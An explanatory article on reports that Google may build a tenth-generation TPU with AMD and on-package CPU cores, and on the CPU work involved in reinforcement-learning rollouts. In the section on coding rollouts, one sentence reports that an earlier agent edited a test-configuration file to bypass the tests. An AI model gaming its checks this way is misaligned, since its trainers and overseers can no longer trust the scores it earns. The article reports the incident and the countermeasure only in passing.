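# Why Google's reported hybrid TPU with AMD would put CPU cores in the chip package for reinforcement learning

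## How are Google's TPUs connected to CPUs today?

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU*, the research firm SemiAnalysis told its clients in August 2026 about market talk that Google was working with the chipmaker AMD on a tenth-generation Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). SemiAnalysis also said that Google and its customers want TPUs with general-purpose processor cores in the same package for reinforcement learning.

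A TPU is Google's own chip for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs and also offers the chips to outside customers. Like other accelerators, a TPU does one kind of computation very fast and leaves the rest to a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in any computer. The first TPU was a plug-in card for a server. Google now links more than 9,000 TPUs in a single machine, but the CPU is still a separate component, some distance from the TPU.

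### What a TPU can and cannot run

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the products. The TPU does this mainly in its matrix-multiply unit, a grid of small multiply-and-add circuits that pass results directly to their neighbours. According to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*, this design lets the unit perform thousands of operations per clock cycle without going back to memory for each one. A vector unit beside it handles operations on long rows of numbers, and a scalar unit handles control flow, such as counting loops and choosing the next instruction.

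A TPU can branch in a limited way, because its scalar unit steps through a program that a compiler has prepared in advance. It does not run Linux, open files, start a web browser or execute a Python test suite. Such programs are long chains of small decisions, such as whether a file exists, whether the parser failed or which function comes next. Each decision depends on the one before, so a TPU's thousands of multipliers can't speed up a single chain. CPUs use their chip area for large caches and for circuits that guess which way a branch will go and start on the work early. They are worse at matrix arithmetic, however. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report on server processors, puts CPUs 100 to 1,000 times behind GPUs, the most common accelerators, in speed and efficiency on AI arithmetic.

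That is why every TPU server also needs a host CPU. The host's software loads the compiled program onto the attached TPUs, sends them data, collects the results and records errors. Wong and Patel call a CPU in this role the head node. A Google Cloud customer who rents TPUs logs in to a Linux virtual machine on the host and can run any code there.

### From CPU memory to the matrix unit

The physical layout is easiest to see by following a passage of, say, 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes) through a server built around Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU.

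The passage starts in the host's ordinary memory (DRAM), on the same circuit board as the CPU. Each group of four Ironwood chips has a host with 960 GB of DRAM. The CPU turns the text into numbers, one per token, and arranges them in a batch. At four bytes per token, the passage takes up 4 kilobytes.

The host then has to send the batch to the TPUs. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), a talk by two of Google's chip designers, has slides that show the CPU hosts and the TPUs in different parts of the rack. Four TPUs share a tray, and each has its own link to the host, made up of sixteen lanes of PCIe Gen5. PCIe is the industry's standard connection between a processor and add-on devices such as graphics cards and fast disks. Each Gen5 lane carries 32 gigabits per second, so sixteen lanes carry about 64 GB/s in each direction, before overheads.

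The other end of the link is the TPU's package, a single housing that holds several pieces of silicon, called dies, close together. Large dies are hard to manufacture without defects, so designers often divide a chip into several smaller dies, called chiplets, and wire them together inside the package. An Ironwood package holds two compute chiplets. The link between them is six times faster than a single link to a neighbouring TPU, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The package also holds eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is also DRAM, but layered and placed right beside the compute chiplets. The short distance leaves room for a very large number of wires. Our 4 kilobytes land in HBM, move into a small memory on the compute chiplet, and then enter the matrix unit. Results that the host needs go back over PCIe.

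| Connection on Ironwood | What it joins | Rate per TPU |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Compute chiplets and the memory in their package | 7,380 GB/s |
| Inter-chip interconnect | One TPU and its neighbours | 1,200 GB/s, both directions together |
| PCIe Gen5, 16 lanes | TPU and host CPU | about 64 GB/s each way |
| Data-center network | The server and the rest of the data center | 12.5 GB/s |

HBM is thus about 115 times as fast as the PCIe link in one direction. An Ironwood chip can read all 192 GB of its HBM in under 30 milliseconds, while filling that memory from the host would take about three seconds. This difference matters for large models, since Google Cloud suggests using the host's DRAM as overflow space for them, at PCIe speed. It matters much less for text. The 1,000 tokens take less than a ten-millionth of a second to cross the link, which is shorter than the fixed delay of starting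 the transfer. A wider link between CPU and TPU would therefore change very little for text, and any gain would have to come from a shorter delay.

Data from another server arrives over the data-center network, which is about five times slower per TPU than PCIe (bottom row of the table). A faster connection between a TPU and its own host doesn't speed up that transfer.

### Where reinforcement learning brings in the CPU

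During pre-training, the early training of a language model, the host mostly prepares text and passes it on. Reinforcement learning (RL) also requires other programs to run during training. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a code repository. The model, running on TPUs, reads the bug report and writes a command, perhaps to open a file. A CPU executes the command in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where a bad command can do no damage, and returns the output as text. The model reads the output and writes the next command, and this repeats until it submits a fix. A CPU then compiles the code, runs the repository's tests and turns the outcome into a score. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the repository with its tools and tests is called the environment. After many rollouts, the TPUs adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, and the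 cycle starts again. The work therefore alternates between matrix arithmetic on TPUs and branching code on CPUs many times within a single rollout. The CPU that runs the sandbox may be the TPU's own host or may be in a separate server elsewhere in the building.

### How many TPUs share a CPU

Wong and Patel list how many accelerators the main vendors attach to each host CPU. The table adds Google's TPU 8i to their four systems, with the ratio from ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

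| Accelerator | Host CPU | Accelerators per CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | Nvidia Vera | 2 |
| AMD MI455X | AMD Venice | 4 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Amazon Graviton5 | 4 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | x86 | 4 (two CPUs for eight TPUs) |
| Google TPU 8i | Google Axion | 2 |

The x86 processors in the Ironwood row are the kind made by Intel and AMD and used in most servers. Axion is Google's own CPU and uses the rival Arm design. By these figures, Google went from relatively few CPUs per TPU to Nvidia's level in one generation.

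The Ironwood row is uncertain because Google Cloud's documentation implies twice as many CPUs per TPU as SemiAnalysis counts. The documentation describes a full Ironwood host as having four TPUs, Intel Emerald Rapids processors and 224 hardware threads, in two NUMA nodes (groups of cores that each have their own nearby memory). An Emerald Rapids processor has at most 64 cores, or 128 threads, so the host must contain two of them, one for every two TPUs. SemiAnalysis's count of two CPUs for eight TPUs does fit the documentation for the sixth generation, Trillium, where eight chips share a host with two NUMA nodes. SemiAnalysis may have carried the older layout forward, or Google may build Ironwood servers in more than one way.

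Ironwood's ratio of CPUs to TPUs affects how much changed with the eighth generation, which Google announced in April 2026 as two chips. TPU 8t is for large-scale pre-training, and TPU 8i is for serving finished models and for sampling, which generates the model's text in every rollout. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, wrote in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the company had "doubled the physical CPU hosts per server" for the 8i. If Ironwood had one CPU for every four TPUs, the 8i has twice as many CPUs per TPU. If Ironwood already had one for every two, the ratio is unchanged and Google has split the same number of CPUs into more hosts. Vahdat's remark that the new design uses NUMA "for isolation" is consistent with either possibility. ServeTheHome gives a ratio only for the 8i, and its description of the 8t tray mentions four TPUs but no number of CPUs.

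Counting processors also hides how many cores each one has. Google's documentation allows a finer comparison for the three generations before the eighth:

| TPU | Host CPU | CPU threads per TPU | Host memory per TPU | Peak 16-bit compute per TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5p | Intel Sapphire Rapids | 52 | 112 GB | 459 teraflops |
| v6e (Trillium) | AMD EPYC Genoa | 45 | 180 GB | 918 teraflops |
| TPU7x (Ironwood) | Intel Emerald Rapids | 56 | 240 GB | 2,307 teraflops |

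From v5p to Ironwood, the arithmetic power of a TPU grew fivefold, while the number of CPU threads supporting it hardly changed and host memory about doubled. This need not be a problem for pre-training on text, because preparing a batch takes little computation compared with the arithmetic that follows. RL ties the two more closely, because a TPU that writes commands five times as fast needs either more CPUs or CPUs that can execute them five times as fast. Wong and Patel describe the same trend across the industry, with accelerators gaining performance per watt much faster than CPUs.

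### What Google says Axion fixed

The 8t and 8i are the first TPUs to use Axion hosts. Google engineers Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) explained in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that these hosts "removed the host bottleneck caused by data preparation latency". A TPU sits idle if it finishes one batch before the CPU has prepared the next. More CPU capacity shortens the preparation or lets the host work further ahead. They also say that Axion has room for "complex data preprocessing and orchestration", where orchestration means the software that starts, schedules and monitors many jobs at once.

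This evidence is thin. Gupta and Mugazambi give no figure for how long TPUs used to wait or how long they wait now. On the 8i, Google changed both the processor type and the number of hosts, so even a measured improvement would not show which change was responsible. Still, Google has acknowledged that the host CPU was holding its TPUs back, even though it has good reason to praise its earlier products. The doubling of hosts also came on the 8i, which Gupta and Mugazambi describe as optimized for post-training, the stage that includes RL. That is consistent with an RL motive but doesn't prove one, because the 8i also serves AI agents to paying users, and agents run tools on CPUs much as rollouts do.

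Another reason Vahdat gives for using Axion is that Google can tune the host and the accelerator together for power use when it designs both. Heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* noted in April that the choice shut AMD and Intel out of the new systems.

On 9 November 2026, Vahdat (2026) announced two more members of the family in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, but its host is an AMD EPYC, an x86 processor, instead of Google's own Axion. Google aims it at governments and regulated companies that need confidential computing, in which hardware keeps a customer's data hidden even from the cloud operator. AMD's announcement, as reported by Gibson (2026) in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, cites its processors' security features and compatibility with x86 software. TechRadar's *Google turned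 to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* says Google probably passed over Axion because Google's audited software for confidential computing runs only on x86.

The other new system, TPU 8i Max, puts two 8i chips in one package. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* lists its host CPU as not stated. On 12 November, the article listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon".

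AMD processors will therefore direct TPUs well before any tenth-generation chip exists, though from outside the package. A separate host also makes the CPU easier to change. For the 8tx, Google replaced an Arm CPU with an x86 one without changing the TPU silicon. If the CPU cores had been inside the package, that change would have required at least a new package.

### Taking the CPU out of the data path

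Google added CPU capacity to the 8i but gave the 8t two features that let data bypass the CPU. Without them, a block of training data from storage arrives at the server's network card, goes into the host's DRAM, and then crosses PCIe to the TPU's HBM. Going through DRAM adds delay and uses the host's memory bandwidth, and it has no benefit if the data is already in its final form.

TPUDirect RDMA removes that stop for traffic between servers. With RDMA (remote direct memory access), the network card reads and writes another device's memory without a CPU copying the bytes. On the 8t, data moves directly between the network card and HBM. Gupta and Mugazambi say this lowers delay and raises the effective bandwidth between TPUs that communicate over the network.

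TPUDirect Storage does the same for files. The TPU exchanges data directly with a fast storage system such as Google's managed version of Lustre, a file system that spreads data over many machines so that a cluster can read it in parallel. Gupta and Mugazambi say this effectively doubles the bandwidth for large transfers. They also report storage access ten times faster than on Ironwood, but only part of that gain comes from bypassing the CPU, because the figure also reflects a faster version of the storage service.

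In both cases the data bypasses the CPU. Software on the host presumably still decides which file to fetch and when, as it does with similar features on GPUs, but those instructions are tiny compared with the data transferred.

The bypass works only for data that already exists in the form the TPU needs, such as prepared training sets or a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A test suite's output does not exist until a CPU has run the tests, so a direct route to HBM cannot supply it sooner. Google is therefore adding CPU capacity to run programs while removing the CPU from transfers that only move data. CPU cores inside the TPU's package would make sense mainly for running programs.

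## What did the August 2026 reports say, and what is confirmed?

The reports of a TPU with CPU cores in its package go back to four sentences that SemiAnalysis wrote for its clients. An X user who posts as Sean quoted them, and Tom's Hardware reprinted them on 16 August 2026, crediting Sean. Other outlets picked up the story within days, including the Chinese technology site IT之家, whose *传闻谷歌找上 AMD，扩展 TPU v10 合作对象* (2026) described the note as leaked. Neither Google nor AMD has confirmed any of it.

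### The SemiAnalysis note

SemiAnalysis cited "market chatter" that AMD and Google were collaborating on "a TPU project" for the tenth generation, or v10. Market chatter is talk among investors, suppliers and other people close to the industry. In the quoted sentences, SemiAnalysis doesn't name a source for this talk or claim to have checked it.

The wording is also broad enough that a TPU project could mean a complete chip, a single chiplet in a package that other companies design, or help with the packaging alone. SemiAnalysis said in September that its paid model of accelerator shipments had estimates for "various v9 / v10" TPUs, so Google probably plans more than one chip for that generation. The four sentences give no release date, number of cores or type of CPU.

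SemiAnalysis added that the project would be AMD's first real involvement in a custom AI chip, even though AMD has a team that designs custom chips for other companies. AMD's best-known custom chips are the processors in PlayStation and Xbox consoles.

SemiAnalysis gave two reasons why Google might choose AMD. The first is AMD's skill in advanced packaging, which means joining several dies very closely. The second is AMD's CPU designs, which SemiAnalysis thought "could also be a draw" because both Google and its customers "are pushing for" CPU cores in the TPU's package to use in reinforcement learning.

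SemiAnalysis reported the AMD project as chatter but stated the demand for on-package CPU cores as a fact. Google could still decide not to build the feature, even if it has pushed for it or customers have asked for it.

SemiAnalysis also didn't name the customers. Vahdat wrote in November that TPUs had nearly 100 customers, including trading firms, universities and the labs that build the most advanced AI models. One of those labs is Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to SemiAnalysis, it has committed to more than a million TPUs and uses them mainly for training. A customer that large could plausibly influence Google's designs, but it is only a guess that Anthropic is pushing for this one.

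The claim about AMD and the claim about CPU cores could each be true without the other:

| | CPU cores in the package | No CPU cores in the package |
|---|---|---|
| AMD takes part | A TPU with AMD's CPU cores, or with another company's cores and AMD's packaging | A conventional TPU that uses AMD's packaging skills |
| AMD takes no part | A TPU with Google's own CPU cores or another supplier's | A conventional TPU from Google's existing partners |

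The August 2026 headlines described a hybrid TPU, developed with AMD, that has CPU cores in the chip package. If the rumors are right, Google might work with AMD with or without putting CPU cores in the package. Demand for on-package cores could also lead Google to add them without AMD.

SemiAnalysis follows the TPU supply chain closely, so its notes deserve some weight, but it sometimes gets details wrong. For example, its count of host CPUs for Ironwood is half what Google's documentation implies.

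### What Tom's Hardware added

Tom's Hardware quoted the SemiAnalysis passage in full, including the words "market chatter". But its opening sentence said more firmly, citing SemiAnalysis, that Google "has teamed up with AMD" to develop one of its tenth-generation TPUs. The headline called the chip a "hybrid" and said Google had reportedly tapped AMD "to design" it. Neither expression appears in the sentences quoted from SemiAnalysis.

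Tom's Hardware argued that Google hardly needs AMD for a conventional TPU, because it has already developed nine generations with Broadcom as the actual silicon designer. (Google has announced only eight, so the count presumably includes an unreleased one.) The article concluded that AMD is unlikely to build the standard v10 chips, which it called v10i for inference (running finished models) and v10t for training. It suggested that Google would instead want something a CPU maker can offer, such as CPU designs, interconnects, packaging expertise or programmable logic (circuits that a customer can reconfigure after manufacture).

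This is reasonable speculation, but its first step is weak. A company that lacks no skill may still add a supplier, for example to get better prices or more engineering capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reported in April that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek had joined Broadcom as a design partner for the eighth-generation TPU. That ended an exclusive role Broadcom had held since 2015. AMD could likewise join as a third design partner and work on an ordinary TPU.

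The list of things AMD might supply also includes interconnects and packaging know-how, which Google could use in a TPU without CPU cores.

### How later articles changed the claim

超能网's *谷歌邀请AMD设计下一代TPU* (2026) appeared on a Chinese hardware site on 17 August, a day after the first article. Its headline states as fact that Google has invited AMD to design the next-generation TPU, but says only that the chip may have CPU cores in its package. SemiAnalysis had instead presented AMD's role as chatter and the push for CPU cores as fact. IT之家 was more careful two days later, calling the story a market rumour in both its headline and its text.

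*Reports* (Patrizio, 2026), an article in the trade publication Network World, attributed the story to "a number of industry reports". Two of its links go to the Tom's Hardware article and Sean's post, so they lead back to the same four sentences. A third goes to a news item about the brokerage Wedbush, which thought a Google–AMD project could be significant. That opinion isn't evidence that the project exists.

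Patrizio also wrote that TPUs and their x86 host CPUs suffer "a considerable lag in communication" because data has to travel from one chip to the other, which, if true, would be a reason to put CPU cores in the TPU's package. He cited Google for this, but the article he linked to is the one in which Gupta and Mugazambi blamed the host bottleneck on slow data preparation.

Preparing data and sending it to the TPU cause separate delays that need different fixes. To illustrate, suppose a CPU needs 50 milliseconds to prepare a batch of data and 1 millisecond to send it to the TPU. Moving the CPU into the TPU's package could save at most 1 millisecond, while a CPU twice as fast would save 25 milliseconds wherever it was. Google's statement is therefore evidence for more or faster CPU cores, but Patrizio treated it as evidence for closer ones. Gupta and Mugazambi also wrote that Axion hosts had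 already removed the bottleneck, and those hosts are in separate packages from the TPUs.

The technology site tbreak made a different mistake. It wrote that SemiAnalysis considers AMD unlikely to build the v10i or v10t, but that was the reasoning of Tom's Hardware. Because SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip supply chain, readers could easily mistake a journalist's inference for inside information.

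tbreak also credits SemiAnalysis with the view that one CPU per accelerator is optimal in some cases. The four quoted sentences contain no such ratio, and tbreak names neither a document nor a type of workload. SemiAnalysis may have written this elsewhere. But tbreak had already credited the firm with someone else's argument, so who first proposed the ratio remains uncertain. The ratio would not settle where to put the CPU in any case. Google could reach one CPU per TPU by doubling the number of separate Axion processors in its TPU 8i servers.

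By October, some coverage no longer expressed any doubt, although the evidence was the same as in August. The headline of *В Google вместе с AMD разрабатывают гибридный ИИ-ускоритель следующего поколения* (2026), from the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы, means "Google and AMD are developing a next-generation hybrid AI accelerator". According to the article's summary, the package will contain a tensor processor and CPU cores. The text cites only "industry reports" and closely resembles Patrizio's August article.

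### Reports of several v10 suppliers

On 26 August, Liu (2026) reported in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES that Google's growing list of TPU partners had prompted wide discussion in the industry about whether Broadcom and MediaTek would lose orders. The headline, *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, suggests that MediaTek at least would gain work on the tenth generation. (An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip designed for one kind of job.)

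A generation with several suppliers could include AMD in a limited role, which fits the phrase "a TPU project" better than headlines about AMD designing the next TPU. But Liu's account is weak support for the AMD rumour, because he wrote ten days after the Tom's Hardware article and the discussion he described may have been partly a reaction to it. Having several suppliers is also no evidence of on-package CPU cores, because Google could divide ordinary training and inference chips among its partners, as it did with the eighth generation.

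### Why Google might want AMD

SemiAnalysis put packaging first and mentioned SoIC in particular, a process in which the manufacturer TSMC stacks dies and bonds them directly, copper to copper. This allows much denser connections than the small solder balls that usually join a die to whatever is below it. AMD has sold CPUs with extra memory stacked this way since 2022. TSMC also offers the process to other chip designers, so Google would be paying AMD for its experience rather than for exclusive access.

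AMD has also already put CPU cores and an accelerator in one package, as the rumoured chip would. tbreak pointed out that AMD's MI300A combines x86 and accelerator chiplets, while Intel has no equivalent for data centers. AMD could therefore offer Google both CPU chiplets and experience placing them beside an accelerator.

Software may be the best reason to want AMD's x86 cores in particular. A sandbox usually starts from an image, a file containing the operating system's files, tools and code for a task. The programs in an image are compiled for one instruction set, the basic commands a processor can run. To run an x86 image on an Arm processor such as Axion, someone has to rebuild it for Arm, or the machine has to translate the instructions while the programs run, which slows them down.

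To use Arm cores, a lab that trains a model on old versions of thousands of code repositories would have to rebuild all its x86 images, including some with outdated components that have no Arm version. It would also have to check that the tests still gave the same results, because in RL a test that fails for the wrong reason gives the model a wrong score. With x86 cores, the lab could use its images as they are.

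AMD already uses this argument for TPU hosts. In the announcement Gibson reported in November, AMD presented x86 compatibility as helpful to companies that want to run inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on TPU 8tx. This is marketing, and AMD gave no example of an RL workload that needs x86. The announcement also concerns a host in a separate package. A customer with x86 images needs x86 cores somewhere in the data center, but they don't have to be inside the TPU's package.

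### Why Google might not need AMD

Google has its own CPU, Axion. According to TechRadar, Google unveiled it in 2024 as its first data-center processor and built it on Neoverse V2, a core design that Arm licenses to other companies. Google could also use Arm cores in a CPU chiplet beside the TPU, without AMD's help. Google has just replaced x86 hosts with Axion in the 8t and 8i, so using AMD's x86 cores in a v10 package would be a partial return to x86.

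Google can also rebuild its own RL environments for Arm, because it controls the software. Outside customers may find this harder, so software compatibility is a stronger reason for them to want x86 than it is for Google. If the chip is mainly for Google's own training, Arm cores would probably be good enough.

The case for AMD is weaker still because Broadcom and MediaTek already work on TPUs, and either could in principle help Google combine a CPU chiplet with its accelerator. AMD would have to offer something better, such as a proven CPU chiplet that is ready sooner.

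Another obstacle is that AMD's Instinct AI accelerators compete with TPUs for customers. To fit AMD's chiplets into a TPU package, Google would have to share details of a future TPU with AMD years before release. EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026) reported that AMD's data-center revenue reached $8.5 billion in the third quarter, up 97% from a year earlier. AMD credited demand for its EPYC processors and the launch of a new Instinct series.

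AMD already supplies host CPUs for other companies' accelerators, so competition doesn't rule out cooperation. But a host CPU connects to the accelerator through PCIe, a public standard, so AMD needs to know little about the accelerator itself. Two companies that design one package have to agree on the power supply, the cooling and the connections between their dies.

AMD's CPU designs and x86 compatibility are the only reasons to choose it that depend on having CPU cores in the package. Its packaging experience would be useful for a TPU with or without them. So even if AMD's role in the tenth-generation TPU were confirmed, that would not show that the chip has CPU cores in its package.

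### TPU 8tx and the position in December 2026

AMD says its fifth-generation EPYC processors power the "host infrastructure" in TPU 8tx, the confidential system Google announced on 9 November. Axion does the same job in the 8t.

Google seems to be using AMD here for security. Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt it in memory to work on it. Anyone who controls the machine could read it there. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) keeps a virtual machine's memory encrypted, even against the server's operator. TechRadar explains that on the 8tx, SEV works with the TPU to extend this protection to the accelerator. The system checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says that prompts, model weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in host memory and on the way to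 the TPU, and that hardware isolates them during computation.

Google has used SEV for years in other confidential services. TechRadar found that Google's list of supported confidential virtual machines includes only AMD and Intel hardware, not Axion. AMD says Google's security experts have also reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. Google would have had to build and test a comparable system on Axion before selling it to governments and banks.

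The EPYC processors have their own sockets and connect to the TPUs over PCIe, so the 8tx does not require CPU cores in the TPU's package. TechRadar, citing ServeTheHome, reports that Google chose a processor family from 2024 because its PCIe Gen5 links match those of the 8t. AMD's newer processors have faster links, but the 8t could not use the extra speed. The 8tx is a new combination of existing parts. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, describes it as optimized for confidential inference and also suitable for small-scale training.

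TechRadar concluded that the 8tx confirms neither the AMD project nor the on-package cores, but thought it made future cooperation between the companies more believable. Even that gives the 8tx too much weight, because Google's sixth-generation Trillium TPUs already have AMD EPYC hosts. The 8tx is evidence that Google, which now has its own CPUs, will still buy AMD's when it has a specific reason.

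As of early December 2026, neither company has announced a joint TPU or a TPU with on-package CPU cores. tbreak reported that neither had commented on the SemiAnalysis note, and TechRadar still called the story a rumour in mid-November. Google Cloud's product page lists nothing newer than the eighth-generation TPUs. The 8i, which the page labels "Optimized for inference and reinforcement learning", has separate host CPUs. The companies' silence is only weak evidence against the project, since chipmakers often say little about products two generations ahead.

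## What do CPUs do while a model is trained by reinforcement learning?

SemiAnalysis said Google and its customers want CPU cores in the TPU's package for reinforcement learning (RL). Whether this makes sense depends on what CPUs do during RL and how close they have to be to the accelerator. The most detailed public accounts come from companies that train on GPUs, including Amazon, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Salesforce. Most of what they describe should apply to TPUs too, because ordinary programs run on CPUs with either accelerator.

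### One coding rollout, step by step

Take the bug-fixing example again, this time with a Python project. The first step is to create a sandbox, and a CPU does that. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe the service that Amazon built for this. The training software asks for a particular image, a number of cores and an amount of memory. The cluster finds a server with enough room and starts the sandbox there. A small program inside the sandbox accepts commands, and the service checks that it answers before the rollout begins. Amazon's coding sandboxes usually have 8 GB of memory and two vCPUs. (A vCPU is typically one hardware thread of a processor that a cloud provider rents out.)

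The server also has to load the repository, which is part of the image. In one set of Amazon's measurements, with images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB, creating a sandbox typically took about 4 seconds if the image was already on the server's disk and about 17 seconds if the server had to download it first. Disk and network speed affect this time at least as much as the CPU does.

Next, the model generates an action. The agent loop, a program that runs on a CPU, puts the bug report into a prompt and turns the text into tokens. The accelerators process the tokens and produce the model's reply, which contains some reasoning and a command, such as a search for the function mentioned in the bug report. The agent loop then extracts the command from the reply.

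A CPU runs the command in the sandbox. Amazon keeps one command-line session open for the whole rollout, so a server the model starts in one turn is still running in the next. The agent loop adds the command's output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the accelerators. The repository stays in the sandbox, and only text passes to and from the accelerators.

This cycle repeats dozens of times. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 107,000 coding rollouts with *Orchard*, an open framework from Microsoft Research for training agents. The rollouts averaged 47.5 turns and about 21,000 tokens, so the average turn added only about 440 tokens, or less than 2 kilobytes at four bytes per token. Larger models produced these rollouts for a smaller model to imitate before RL, but they worked in the same kind of sandbox that RL uses.

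When the model submits its fix, a CPU runs the project's tests. Amazon's trainer first extracts the patch (the lines the model changed) and applies it in a second sandbox made from the same image. It leaves out changes to test-configuration files because an earlier agent used one to bypass the tests.

The test result becomes the reward, for example 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Amazon and Microsoft then compare several attempts at the same task, using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each rollout gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did:

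advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successes get an advantage of about +1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. A CPU can do this arithmetic in microseconds.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Orchard therefore makes sixteen attempts at each task and chooses eight for training, including three to five successes if possible. The eight it leaves out each needed a sandbox and a test run too.

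For each chosen rollout, the trainer receives the tokens, the reward and a mark on every token the model wrote. The marks keep the trainer from teaching the model to imitate the sandbox's output. At four bytes each, 21,000 tokens take up 84 kilobytes.

Finally, accelerators update the model's weights, and the new weights go to the accelerators that generate the next rollouts. Orchard's best coding model has 35 billion weights, or 70 GB at two bytes each. That is more than 800,000 times the size of one rollout's tokens.

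### Code sandboxes, browsers and physics simulators

A coding sandbox needs a lot of memory relative to its CPU use. Its cores are mostly idle while the model writes the next command, but its files, running programs and command-line session have to stay in place. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that about 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use on average no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they request.

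Memory therefore runs out first. One of Amazon's server types has enough vCPUs for 46 coding sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. This is partly because Amazon reserves the full 8 GB for each sandbox, even if the sandbox uses less. In a sample of 198 sandboxes from various users, memory use averaged 1.9% of the amount requested. DeepSeek promises its sandboxes more memory and CPU time than a server has, assuming they won't all need it at once, and has run at least 3,200 containers on one server this way.

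Sandboxes also need a lot of disk space. In one week, DeepSeek's containers drew on 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, each of which holds a task's repository and its dependencies. Together they took up 82.8 TB. A typical image served only three sandboxes within a job, so keeping a copy on every server would help little. In DeepSeek's samples, sandboxes read only 4% to 13% of an image's data, depending on the programming language. DeepSeek therefore keeps the images in shared storage and fetches data when a program first reads it. To run such sandboxes, CPU cores in a TPU's package would need access to similarly large memory and storage.

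Browser and desktop environments need more computing resources because each one has to run a graphical program or even a whole operating system. DeepSeek runs many of its computer-use tasks in microVMs, small virtual machines with their own operating-system kernel. For tasks that need a complete commercial operating system or 3D graphics, it uses full virtual machines, which use the most resources of any of its sandboxes. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes a system for training computer-use agents that allows 16 desktop environments to run on each host at a time, with separate limits of four starting up and eight finishing. A desktop environment also returns screenshots, which are much larger than the text from a command line, and may need a GPU to draw the screen.

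A faster CPU can't do much to shorten the wait for a slow website, however. Orchard's browser agent has an action that waits for a page to load, by default for three seconds. Some web tasks don't need a local browser. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used *MCP-Universe RL*, a training framework from Salesforce, to train a research agent that sends its queries to an online search service and reads pages through another service. Most of the work of searching and reading then happens on other companies' computers.

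MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator for robots, repeatedly calculates forces and contacts to work out where everything will be a moment later. According to *Zetta ζ* (2026), which describes a system for training robot agents, MuJoCo environments use the host's CPU and memory for these steps and commonly use a GPU to draw the images. A simulator should need much less disk space than a coding sandbox because it has no repository or package collection to load. Its CPU cores are also likely to be busier during an action, since moving a robot arm takes many simulation steps.

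*Zetta ζ* adds that robot agents rely on small CPU calculations, such as collision checks, that should take microseconds. A network round trip would be too slow for these, so they have to run on the same server as the program that uses them, but that program doesn't have to be on an accelerator's host. Some physics calculations don't need a CPU, because MuJoCo has a version that runs on GPUs and TPUs.

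### Orchestration

The agent loop can easily handle one rollout, but a single job at DeepSeek may request as many as 32,000 sandboxes within a short time. Orchestration software has to start them, connect each one to the model and deal with those that fail.

Orchard divides the work among four services. The trainer updates the weights and the inference service generates the model's replies, both using accelerators. The other two services run on CPUs. The sandbox service executes commands and tests, and the agent loop connects the sandbox to the inference service. The services exchange messages over the network, so an operator can enlarge or restart one without rebuilding the others.

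Requests need routing both to and from the model. A router distributes incoming requests among the inference servers. Sending a request to the server that handled the rollout's last turn can save a lot of computation, because that server may still have the rollout's KV cache, the stored intermediate results from processing earlier text. Another server might have to process the whole conversation again.

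Orchard sends each command directly to the sandbox's network address. Commands usually go through the central control server of Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers, and that server can become a bottleneck. Peng and colleagues measured an average of 0.28 seconds per command for Orchard, compared with 0.75 seconds for E2B and 2.05 seconds for Modal, two commercial services. Over 47.5 turns, Orchard's commands take about 13 seconds in total.

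Scheduling determines when and on which server each piece of work starts. One group of Amazon's runs created an average of 1.8 sandboxes per second, but 132 in one second when two runs started together. Even if the servers have room for them all, the shared software that assigns network addresses or approves requests may fall behind. Amazon therefore limits how fast each job can create sandboxes.

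Luo and colleagues organize scheduling in MCP-Universe RL as a pipeline with three stages:

1. Acquire an environment. The software starts a container and prepares the task. CPU and host memory limit how many environments it can set up at once.
2. Run the episode. The model and the environment take turns. The GPU sets the limit, because generating text takes most of the time.
3. Evaluate the result. For coding tasks, the software runs hidden tests in the container that the model has just edited.

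The stages overlap, so some rollouts can generate text while others are still waiting for a container. If every stage has the same number of workers, rollouts whose environment is ready may wait for a second-stage worker while the GPU has spare capacity. By default, the framework therefore gives the second stage at least twice as many workers as the first.

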